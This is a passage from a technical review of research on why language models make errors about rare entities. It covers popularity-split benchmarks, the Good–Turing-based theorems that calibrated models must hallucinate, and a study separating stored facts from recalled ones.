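$$0.081 \times 0.74 + 0.200 \times 0.63 + 0.719 \times 0.50 = 0.55.$$

For disasters, the same two calculations give 0.79 and 0.66, because only 20 of the 1,000 disasters are in the head. Someone who asks about the most looked-up disasters should therefore expect noticeably higher accuracy than the published average.

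The researchers also compared the river lengths in the responses with those in Wikidata, which does not require a language model as judge. In the tail, the average error was 17% for GPT-5, 63% for Llama-3-8B and 80% for Qwen-2.5-7B, the third model in the study. In the head, it was 10%, 7% and 3%, respectively. GPT-5 did best on torso rivers, with an average error of 4%. A few bad values can dominate these averages. For example, Wikidata gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia gave 156, so a model that agreed with Wikipedia would be off by 9,650%. The comparison covers only 420 tail rivers for GPT-5, compared with 507 for Qwen, so GPT-5 may have left out some of the lengths it was least likely to get right.

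### Tests that find a small effect or none

*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) tested whether models can reason about rare entities, not just recall facts about them. One of its 15,000 questions asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. One acceptable answer is that An was born in 2003, long after Choi became president in 1979. The researchers split the questions in half by the popularity of the entities, measured by the number of Wikidata statements about them. They built both halves from the same patterns of reasoning so that only popularity would differ.

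| Model | Correct, popular half | Correct, long-tail half | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 39.2% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% | 0.7 |

All five models did slightly worse on the long-tail half. With 7,500 questions in each half, a difference of less than about 1.5 points could easily be chance, so the test shows no clear effect for o3 or DeepSeek-V3.2.

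This is probably partly because each question states the outcome, and a model can often guess a plausible cause, such as age or citizenship, without knowing anything about the person. Comparing two halves of the entities also gives a milder contrast than comparing the most famous with the most obscure. Toroghi and colleagues then checked the individual statements in the answers that the grader had marked correct. Unsupported statements were common in both halves and more common in the long-tail half, so a model could give an acceptable explanation and still make up details.

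Giordano and Razniewski found that the effect of popularity depends on the model. They asked models to list everything they knew about an entity as short statements. They measured precision and coverage (which they call recall), the share of facts from a set of reference documents that a model's list includes. They grouped entities by the number of statements Wikidata has about them and tested 200 in each group.

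| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coverage | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Coverage | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Coverage | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

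Only DeepSeek V3.2 was clearly more precise about the most popular group. GPT-5.4's lists for rare entities were mostly less complete rather than less accurate. The prompt encouraged this with instructions that 5 or 10 facts might be enough for a less popular subject and that models should return an empty list for a subject they didn't know. Braslavski and colleagues simply asked for descriptions, and GPT-5 produced almost as many facts about rare entities as about popular ones. Precision may therefore fall less with rarity when the prompt allows a model to give few facts or none.

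Llama 4 Scout's precision is flat for a different reason. The model covered less than a tenth of the reference facts even for the most popular group, so it had little knowledge to lose as entities became rarer. Caution doesn't explain the flat precision, since the model described 91 of the 100 invented entities in the same benchmark, compared with 22 for GPT-5.4. The least popular group also isn't especially obscure, because every entity in the benchmark has at least ten Wikidata statements.

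Models may also make errors about lesser-known people because they tend to answer with famous names. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions. Each question gives a description that fits two similar scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. In one example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the added fact is that the scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics.

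In 61.3% of the questions, the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one, by a score combining page views, page length and external links. All eight combinations of model and reasoning setting were wrong less often on these questions than on the rest, whereas a simple preference for famous names would produce more errors on them. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, for example, was wrong on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the rest. It was also wrong on 5.1% of questions where at least one candidate was in the top 1% for fame, compared with 10.9% of the others.

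These results count against the idea that models simply prefer famous scientists, but they fit well with an effect of rarity, because a model that knows a great deal about Einstein can easily rule him out. Hu and colleagues favoured pairs with detailed profiles when selecting candidates, so the benchmark is a weak test of how models handle truly obscure scientists.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* did find a preference for famous names in 22 models. When the researchers changed only the popularity of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied widely, and models often picked a well-known wrong option over an obscure right one. The two findings are compatible because Scientist QA always includes a fact that rules out the wrong candidate, and a model is more likely to have learned that fact about a famous person. An ordinary multiple-choice question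 may not include a fact that rules out the famous name.

### How much of the gap comes from the grading

Rare entities tend to have short Wikipedia pages, so a checker may reject a true statement because the page doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported statements. Only 13 directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another 7 counted as errors because the page left out something it should have included if it were true, and 3 were annotators' mistakes. Similarly, across the 20 models that Giordano and Razniewski tested, the reference documents contradicted 11.5% of the statements and neither confirmed nor contradicted 24.2%.

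Braslavski and colleagues tested the effect of thin pages by adding Wikipedia search results to the evidence. GPT-5's precision on tail rivers rose only from 0.50 to 0.53, so by this test thin pages explain about 3 points of its gap between head and tail rivers. The gap shrank from 24 points to 13, but mostly because precision on head rivers fell from 0.74 to 0.66. Extra evidence can't change whether a statement is true, so that fall must come from the checking. The checker saw only five paragraphs for each fact, and the search results probably displaced useful paragraphs from the longer pages. By the same test, thin pages explain none of the gap on disasters or cars, where precision in the tail fell slightly. The true effect could be larger, since Wikipedia as a whole may contain little about an obscure river.

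Automatic graders also make mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model than GPT-5, checked RiDiC's English responses. Giordano and Razniewski compared their grader with human judgements on 200 statements and found 80% agreement. The grader accepted 91.5% of the statements taken from Wikipedia but only 56.2% of those taken from web pages in its own reference set, partly because some of the web statements were off-topic. It accepted only 2.2% of deliberately false statements. A grader like this errs mainly by rejecting true statements, which could lower the scores of rare entities more if their facts appear mostly on scattered web pages.

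But grading can't account for the whole gap. PopQA and the tests by Kandpal and colleagues used string matching on short answers, and both found large drops. The comparison of river lengths also found large drops for the two smaller models. Ambiguous names probably explain only part of these drops.

The choice of popularity measure can create or hide a gap. When GPT-5 described disasters in Chinese, its precision was 0.45 in the head, 0.47 in the torso and 0.39 in the tail, a much smaller drop than in English. The tiers were based on English page views, which are a poor guide to what Chinese readers look up about disasters. The Chinese results are also less reliable overall. On translated biographies that people had already graded, the checker's scores averaged 7.8 points lower than the human scores.

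Excluding very short articles biases the results in the opposite direction from strict grading. Braslavski and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion tilts RiDiC towards popular entities, and models probably know least about the entities it removes. Published results for the tail may therefore overstate models' errors on the entities they include, but still understate errors on rare entities in general.

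### Whether the gap has narrowed

None of these studies gave several generations of one model family the same test and split the results by popularity, so the evidence about change over time is indirect. RiDiC allows a comparison between a small model from 2024, Llama-3-8B, and a much larger one from 2025, GPT-5. On rivers, precision fell by 33 points from head to tail for Llama-3-8B and by 24 points for GPT-5. But the share of unsupported statements grew by a similar factor for both, from 42% to 75% for Llama-3-8B (a factor of 1.8) and from 26% to 50% for GPT-5 (1.9). On disasters, it grew by a factor of 2.0 for Llama-3-8B and 3.1 for GPT-5. GPT-5 made fewer errors in every tier, but its improvement was proportionally greater in the head. Someone who judges GPT-5 by its answers about famous disasters will therefore underestimate its error rate on obscure ones by a larger factor than someone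 who judges Llama-3-8B the same way.

There is better evidence that newer models know more about less popular entities in absolute terms. Giordano and Razniewski ran nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on 200 randomly chosen entities. The F1 score, which here combines precision and coverage, rose from 0.135 to 0.443. Precision stayed between 75% and 88%, which implies coverage rose from about 7% to about 30%. With the same prompt and grader, GPT-5.4 covered 24% of the facts about the least popular group, more than three times what GPT-3.5 Turbo covered for a typical entity.

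Progress wasn't steady. GPT-5 scored only 0.165 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.234, mainly because their coverage dropped sharply. The models are unlikely to have lost knowledge and regained it between releases, so these scores must partly reflect how much information each model tends to give. GPT-5.4, the newest model in these studies with results split by popularity, still covered 14 points less for the least popular group than for the most popular one.

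## Facts seen once or never: the statistical argument that models must confabulate

A model can't recall a fact that its training text never contained, so if it answers a question about that fact, it will usually be wrong. Nobody can count these missing facts directly, but statisticians can estimate their share from the facts that the text contains exactly once. Two theorems use this estimate to set a lower bound on a model's error rate.

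### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose someone opens ten random passages about rivers in a large library and notes which river each one describes:

Yangtze, Rio Grande, Yangtze, Yare, Colorado, Yangtze, Rio Grande, Pequonnock, Colorado, Yangtze.

The missing mass is the probability that the next passage describes a river that isn't on this list. The Good–Turing estimate of it, published by I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of items seen exactly once, $\Phi_1$, divided by the sample size, $n$. Only the Yare and the Pequonnock appear once, so the estimate is 2/10, or 20%.

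To see why this works, take one of the ten passages at random and treat it as the newcomer. Its river is new to the other nine passages only if it is a singleton, which happens two times in ten. The singleton share is therefore correct on average for a sample of nine, and a tenth passage changes little. If river $u$ has probability $p(u)$, the averages over many samples are

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Phi_1}{n}\right] = \sum_u p(u)\,(1-p(u))^{n-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_u p(u)\,(1-p(u))^{n}.$$

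The two sums differ by at most $1/n$. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) also showed that for large samples the average squared error is at most about $0.62/n$, whatever the distribution. That corresponds to a typical error of up to about 25 percentage points for ten passages, which makes the estimate of 20% nearly useless, but less than a tenth of a point for a million passages.

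### Why a calibrated model makes things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applies this estimate to language models. In its setting, the training documents are independent draws from a fixed source. Each contains at most one fact, and every fact is true. The facts are also arbitrary, meaning that knowing some doesn't help anyone work out the others. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday.

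The theorem concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in the source, on average, with that same probability.

Suppose that facts missing from the training data make up 20% of what the source would produce next. A calibrated model must then give about 20% of its own probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, because there are many more lunches that Wilkins didn't eat than lunches that she did. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability,

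$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Kalai and Vempala also showed that the lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be much higher. They constructed a model that memorises every training fact and, at a rate equal to the singleton rate, outputs a random statement absent from its training data. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate no higher than the singleton rate.

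In this construction, the model reproduces every singleton correctly, and all its errors are on facts absent from the training data. Singletons matter in the theorem only because their number measures how much the training data missed.

### The birthday example and the second theorem

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

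The earlier theorem gives only a weak bound for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term with the factor of 300 would subtract 82 percentage points. The theorem in the 2025 paper handles such cases and adds questions and the option of answering "I don't know". Each question $c$ has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. Let $\mathcal{E}_c$ be the set of wrong answers, which has 364 members for a birthday. The training data consists of $N$ questions, each paired with its correct answer or with "I don't know", which counts as valid.

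The proof turns the generating model into a judge of whether statements are valid. The judge faces a test in which half the examples are valid ones from the training source and half are random errors. It calls an answer valid if the model gives that answer a probability above $1/K$, where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues then show that the model's error rate as a writer, $\mathrm{err}$, is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "Is-It-Valid"):

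$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta.$$

Here $\mathcal{V}_c$ is the set of valid responses, which are the correct answer and "I don't know". The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers above the threshold and the probability the training source gives to them.

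The judge can err by accepting a false answer or rejecting a true one. If it accepts a false answer, the model gives that answer more than $1/K$ of its probability, at least twice the answer's weight in the test. If it rejects a true one, the model must still give the answers below the threshold about as much total probability as the source does, or $\delta$ would be large. Only a little of that probability can fall on valid answers, since there are at most two per question and each has a low probability, so the rest falls on errors.

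If the training data never gave a person's birthday, the judge has nothing to go on. Whichever dates it accepts, its expected error rate for that person is one half, and doubling it gives one. Every unanswered question therefore adds its full weight to the floor, and the total weight of these questions is the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by $N$. With at least 99% probability,

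$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

There is also a calibrated model whose error rate, with the same probability, is at most

$$\mathrm{sr} - \frac{\mathrm{sr}}{\max_c|\mathcal{E}_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

### When the floor is high enough to matter

For birthdays, the term for the number of wrong answers is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points. The sampling term depends heavily on the amount of data. The table assumes perfect calibration ($\delta = 0$), and its third and fourth columns also assume a singleton rate of 20%.

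| Training mentions | Sampling term | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate that the best calibrated model need not exceed | Singleton rate needed for any floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | No floor | 32.9% | 90.8% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% | 12.3% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% | 2.0% |

At 100 million mentions, the theorem places the best achievable error rate between 18% and 20%. At one million, the minimum error rate it guarantees is less than half of the singleton rate. The proof probably makes the sampling term much larger than necessary, since the Good–Turing estimate is typically off by less than a tenth of a percentage point at that size. $N$ counts only mentions of the kind of fact in question, so it may be small for a narrow subject even in a corpus of trillions of words.

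The floor also depends on the number of possible answers. With ten wrong answers per question, the second term is 20 points. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the term rises to 200 points and there is no floor.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts just after pretraining. This is easy to misread, because the theorem's singleton rate is the number of birthdays that appear once divided by the total number of mentions, not by the number of people. Suppose a corpus gives the birthdays of 100 people, 20 of them once and 80 of them ten times each. A fifth of the birthdays appear only once, but there are 820 mentions, so the singleton rate is 20/820, or about 2.4%.

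The theorem applies to a real model only as far as four assumptions hold: the facts follow no pattern, questions cover them in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, the model is calibrated, and it abstains no more often than abstentions occur in its training text.

### Facts with a partial pattern

Birthdays follow almost no pattern, but many facts about rare entities do. For example, a model can guess countries in PopQA from a name. A model that can guess such facts better than chance can confabulate less often than the minimum rate given by the statistical argument.

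Kalai and Vempala allow for some patterns by letting the most likely unseen statement be up to $r$ times as likely to be true as the average one. This multiplies the term for the ratio of facts to falsehoods by $r$. If there are a million falsehoods for every fact, that term is 0.03 points without any pattern and 0.3 points when $r$ is 10. Weak patterns therefore matter little where falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as with lunches or citations. But strong patterns matter a lot, and Kalai and Vempala exclude people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model could learn the habit and predict meals it had never read about.

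Models also make errors when the singleton rate is low and the theorem gives no reason to expect them. Authors, publishers and indexes all publicise a new paper, so its title should appear many times in web text, and the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, suggests that neural networks may be a less reliable way to store titles than a database built from the same text.

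### Users who don't ask in proportion to the text

The floor applies when users ask about subjects in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Suppose a corpus is a random sample of 14.4 million mentions from the idealised distribution of a million names, so that the rarest name should appear once on average. About 1.5% of the mentions will be singletons, and the missing mass will also be about 1.5%, but roughly 15% of the names won't appear at all. If each name has one fact and a model remembers everything it reads, the model will lack the answer to about 1.5% of questions when users ask in proportion to mentions, and to about 15% when they are equally likely to ask about every name.

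Kalai and Vempala reply that prompts from a different distribution may make hallucination even more likely. That is true for archivists and others who ask mostly about obscure subjects, but people who ask mostly about celebrities will see fewer errors than the lower bound for the whole corpus implies.

The estimate also leaves out anything newer than the training cut-off, such as a hurricane that formed last month. It is based on the number of singletons in older text, and it assumes that the next mention comes from the same unchanging source.

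### What counts as appearing once

Web text is often duplicated. If five sites reprint an obituary, a simple count gives five mentions of the birthday, although only one person wrote it down. Such copies lower the measured singleton rate without reducing the number of facts missing from the corpus. Developers work hard to remove duplicates, which partly corrects the count.

Paraphrases cause the opposite mistake, because a search for exact wording would count "born on 8 June" and "her birthday is June 8th" as two separate singletons. The 2025 theorem avoids this by assuming that each fact can be written only one way, and Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations, if anything, when there are several. Kalai and Vempala instead count the underlying information, however a document words it, but they concede that calibration may then be computationally infeasible to measure.

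The singleton rate of a real corpus is hard to measure, even with all the text available. Entity linking, which Kandpal and colleagues used, finds documents that mention the right names but may not state the fact. Counting singletons would require a program that recognises a fact in any wording.

### Calibration after post-training

We can expect a model to be calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining rewards the model for giving high probability to real text. If the model gave too much total probability to the answers it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its score, so training should remove the excess. The quantity $\delta$ is the size of the slope of the training loss with respect to this scaling, so $\delta$ is zero at a minimum of the loss.

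Deployed models then go through post-training, which changes their behaviour with human feedback and other rewards. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. When the miscalibration $\delta$ is large, the theorem permits any error rate, including zero.

Kalai and colleagues accept this objection and state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training. They note that a program with a fixed database of questions and answers, plus a calculator, could answer "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. In the *Nature* version, they add that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated. By the theorem, with 100 million mentions and a singleton rate of 20%, an error rate of 1% requires a miscalibration $\delta$ of at least 17 points.

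A large $\delta$ does not guarantee a low error rate, because a model can also become miscalibrated by guessing too confidently. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala argues that current post-training encourages overconfident guessing by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

A small experiment shows the trade-off between calibration and hallucination. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used artificial records of people, each with a name, birth date, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on samples of these records. Hallucination rose from almost nothing, roughly in a straight line, as the singleton rate increased. When Miao and Kearns gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the sample, miscalibration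 increased and hallucination fell, in some cases by half. The fall was largest where singletons were most common.

This supports the role of the theorem's two main quantities, but under conditions very close to its assumptions. The records were nearly free of patterns, and n-gram models are far simpler than current language models. The extra weight probably worked by making the models repeat familiar records, which would be little help to someone asking about an unfamiliar one.

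### Models that decline to answer

A model that replies "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, so any proof of a minimum error rate must assume something about abstention. The 2025 theorem assumes that the model is calibrated. If 99% of the responses to a certain kind of question in the training data are answers and 1% are admissions of ignorance, a calibrated model responds in the same proportions, even to questions whose answers it never saw. Ordinary text rarely includes admissions of ignorance about obscure birthdays, because people who don't know a birthday seldom write about it. Adding such admissions to the training data would help, but only to the extent that they replaced answers.

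Post-trained models can depart from this pattern. GPT-4 abstained on 65% of the tail questions in Sun and colleagues' test, surely more often than web text does, so the theorem's lower bound doesn't apply to a model like that. However, the model has to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, and GPT-4 still gave wrong answers to nearly half of the tail questions it attempted. Kalai and colleagues argue, separately from the theorem, that such answers persist because benchmarks reward guessing.

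### Hallucination without calibration

Calibration may be the argument's weakest premise. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the argument can do without it, though with a tradeoff. They replace calibration with the innovation rate, $g(U)$, the probability that a model outputs a statement that does not appear in its training data. They write $g(H)$ for the hallucination rate.

One direction is trivial. If the training data is entirely true, every false statement must be new, so a model that hallucinates also innovates. For the other direction, Das and Srivastava keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: that at most $K$ statements are true, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be one of them. If there are $|U|$ unseen statements, then for any chosen failure probability $\gamma$ above $K/|U|$, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

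$$g(H) \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\gamma\,|U|}\right).$$

Suppose there are a million true statements and a billion unseen ones. Then, with 99% confidence, at least 90% of the probability the model gives to new statements falls on false ones. If the other two assumptions hold, this result applies regardless of how the model was trained or whether it is calibrated, so it also covers post-trained models.

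A second bound holds with even higher confidence. The hallucination rate is at least $g(U)/(K+1)$ with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$. Das and Srivastava explain this bound with two strategies. If a model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of that probability will fall on false ones, because true ones are so scarce. If it concentrates on one new statement instead, that statement will almost certainly be false, because nothing distinguishes the true ones.

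Das and Srivastava's innovation result also avoids an additional assumption that Kalai and Vempala's strongest bound needs, that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Without that assumption, Kalai and Vempala's correction term grows with the size of the training set until the bound becomes vacuous, which might suggest that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't weaken as the data grows, though more data can still help by reducing how often the model innovates.

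When Das and Srivastava translate the result back into missing mass, they need the calibration assumption again, and the bound weakens because the missing mass is divided by $K+1$. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is at most 0.00002%. They fairly describe this as a qualitative recovery of the earlier conclusion, but the bound is too small to matter in practice. The bound in terms of the innovation rate is much more useful, and a developer with access to the training data can estimate that rate directly.

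The assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods is still strong. Current models constantly write sentences that appear nowhere in their training data, and most of these are true because they rephrase or combine known facts. To allow for rephrasing, Das and Srivastava added a second count that treated a statement as new only if its meaning was far enough from every training statement. They trained n-gram models on 2,350 short customer reviews and had a person and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share judged not to be reviews closely followed the innovation rate under both counts. But a plausible review need not be true, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

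### Where the floor is high

Kalai and Vempala extended their theorem to several kinds of fact at once, each with its own singleton rate, miscalibration and lower bound on the hallucination rate. That bound can therefore be high in one slice of a benchmark without showing in the average.

Suppose a corpus has 100 million mentions of birthdays, 98 million for well-known people and 2 million for obscure ones. Singletons make up 0.1% of the mentions for well-known people and 40% for obscure people, so the overall singleton rate is 0.9%. At this corpus size, the 2025 theorem gives a floor on the error rate only when the singleton rate is above 2.0%, so it gives none for the average. For obscure people alone, subtracting the correction terms of 8.6 and 0.5 points from 40% leaves a floor of 31%. A benchmark that sampled questions in proportion to mentions could report more than 99% accuracy for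 a model that answered roughly a third of the questions about obscure people incorrectly.

This calculation requires the model to be calibrated on the obscure group itself, which good overall calibration doesn't ensure. The reasoning about pretraining should also apply to that group if the model can recognise which questions belong to it, because the model could then improve its score by adjusting its probabilities for those questions alone.

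The theorem also suggests which kinds of fact should have high floors. National capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is practically zero. Celebrities' birthdays also appear many times, while the dates in a local obituary or the details in town meeting minutes may appear once. Collecting more text may not remove the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in long-tailed data, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once even as the dataset grows, because new text brings in new names.

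The statistical argument does not give an error rate for a particular deployed model. Developers rarely publish the training text needed to calculate a singleton rate, post-training changes both calibration and how often a model declines to answer, and a product that searches the web can find facts missing from its model's training text. The theorem also does not identify which answers are wrong.

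The statistical argument also can't explain why accuracy keeps rising well beyond a fact's second appearance in the training data. The ideal learner in the proof needs to see a fact only once. BLOOM-176B answered only 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. If a third of such documents give enough information to answer the question, as in Kandpal and colleagues' sample, the relevant fact had typically appeared about three times in the training data. Missing facts can therefore account for only a small part of those errors. In most cases, the model either failed to store a fact it had seen or stored the fact but failed to produce it.

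## Whether the model lacks a rare fact or cannot recall it

Researchers say a model has encoded a fact if the fact is stored in its parameters, and that it recalls the fact if it can produce it in reply to an ordinary question. Early studies of rare entities mostly attributed failures to missing storage. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, estimated how many more parameters a model would need to perform as well as people. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) that recall is now the larger problem in the best models.

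### A test that separates storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues compare a model's answers to different prompts about the same fact. They need only the answers, so the test also works on models whose parameters are secret.

They define a fact as a statement about two entities: the subject, which comes first in the source text, and the object, which comes later. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. The model responds to each prompt $q$ eight times, and a second model grades the responses. If $c_q$ of them are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade is

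$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

Abstentions and partly correct answers don't count either way. The model passes if its grade is above 0.5.

Each fact $f$ has a set of prompts that test encoding, $\mathcal{E}_f$, and a set of questions that test knowledge, $Q_f$. The two definitions are

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5, \qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5.$$

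A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes any one of the encoding prompts, because reproducing the fact in a single context is enough to show that it is stored. It counts as knowing the fact only if it answers every question correctly, regardless of phrasing or direction.

One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In the first encoding prompt, the model has to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. The second gives the same opening, then asks for the bassist's name. The four knowledge questions leave out the article. Two direct questions, one formal and one casual, ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians from Friends Again. Two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band.

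Suppose a model completes the article correctly and names Paterson when asked, but can't name the band when the question mentions only Paterson and Friends Again. This model counts as encoding the fact but not knowing it. Calderon and colleagues then repeat the four questions with thinking, where the model writes intermediate text before it answers. They use the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles.

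| Profile | Encoded | Known |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

In the last case, the model may have deduced the answer from other facts, or the encoding prompts may have failed to detect a fact it had stored. The encoding prompts are always run without thinking, so that a deduced answer isn't counted as a stored fact.

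### What the best models have stored

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 Wikipedia facts and collected more than four million answers from 13 models. GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. The table profiles seven of the models. Its last column divides direct recall by the share of facts the model encoded.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Encoded facts recalled directly |
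|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6% |

Even with thinking, GPT-5.2 failed to recall 17.6% of the facts despite having encoded them, and it failed to encode another 6.8%. Failed recall therefore accounts for 72% of its failures, and for 87% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

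These shares depend partly on the definitions, which require less evidence to count a fact as encoded than to count it as known. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. A benchmark that asked only the direct questions would therefore leave out roughly half of GPT-5's failures of direct recall.

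The encoding prompts may also make the facts too easy to guess, since they include about 100 words of an article. Gemma 3 1B passed them for only 14% of the facts, so the text rarely makes the answer obvious. But a stronger model could guess better from the same text, so some of the 95% to 98% may be guesses.

Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions. In this format, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, which suggests that the models had stored the link in both directions and failed only to produce it. However, in their test of married couples, He and colleagues found that their version of OLMo confirmed fewer marriages when the obscure spouse came first, even though it only had to recognise the fact. A weaker model may lack one direction of a link that a frontier model has stored in both, particularly when one of the people is very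 obscure.

### Rare facts are mostly stored but harder to recall

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of about 21 points.

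Multiplying the two rates gives the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro both encoded and directly recalled, which was about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, it would have recalled 63% of them. Encoding therefore explains about 3 points of the 24-point gap, and recall explains the rest. The recall gap was also much larger than the encoding gap in nine of the other 12 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which were much worse at encoding rare facts.

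Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of the rare facts it had encoded by 20.1 points and of the popular ones by 11.3 points, which narrowed the gap to 12.5 points. By these figures, the model still failed on about 21% of all the rare facts, and it had never encoded about a quarter of the facts it failed on. Facts the model never encoded therefore account for a larger share of its errors with thinking than without it.

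### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking helps models answer questions such as where Oasis first played, which is surprising because such questions don't require a chain of reasoning. One possible explanation is that thinking only makes a model's answers more varied, giving it more chances to be right by luck. A model that was wrong in all eight of its answers might then be right in two.

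For models specifically trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, Calderon and colleagues rejected the explanation that thinking helps by making answers more varied. More varied answers would increase the number of questions a model gets right at least once, but wouldn't make it right nearly every time. The researchers therefore counted the questions each model answered correctly in at least one of eight tries, at least two, and so on. In these models, thinking raised the count for both low and high thresholds, so their answers had become more reliable.

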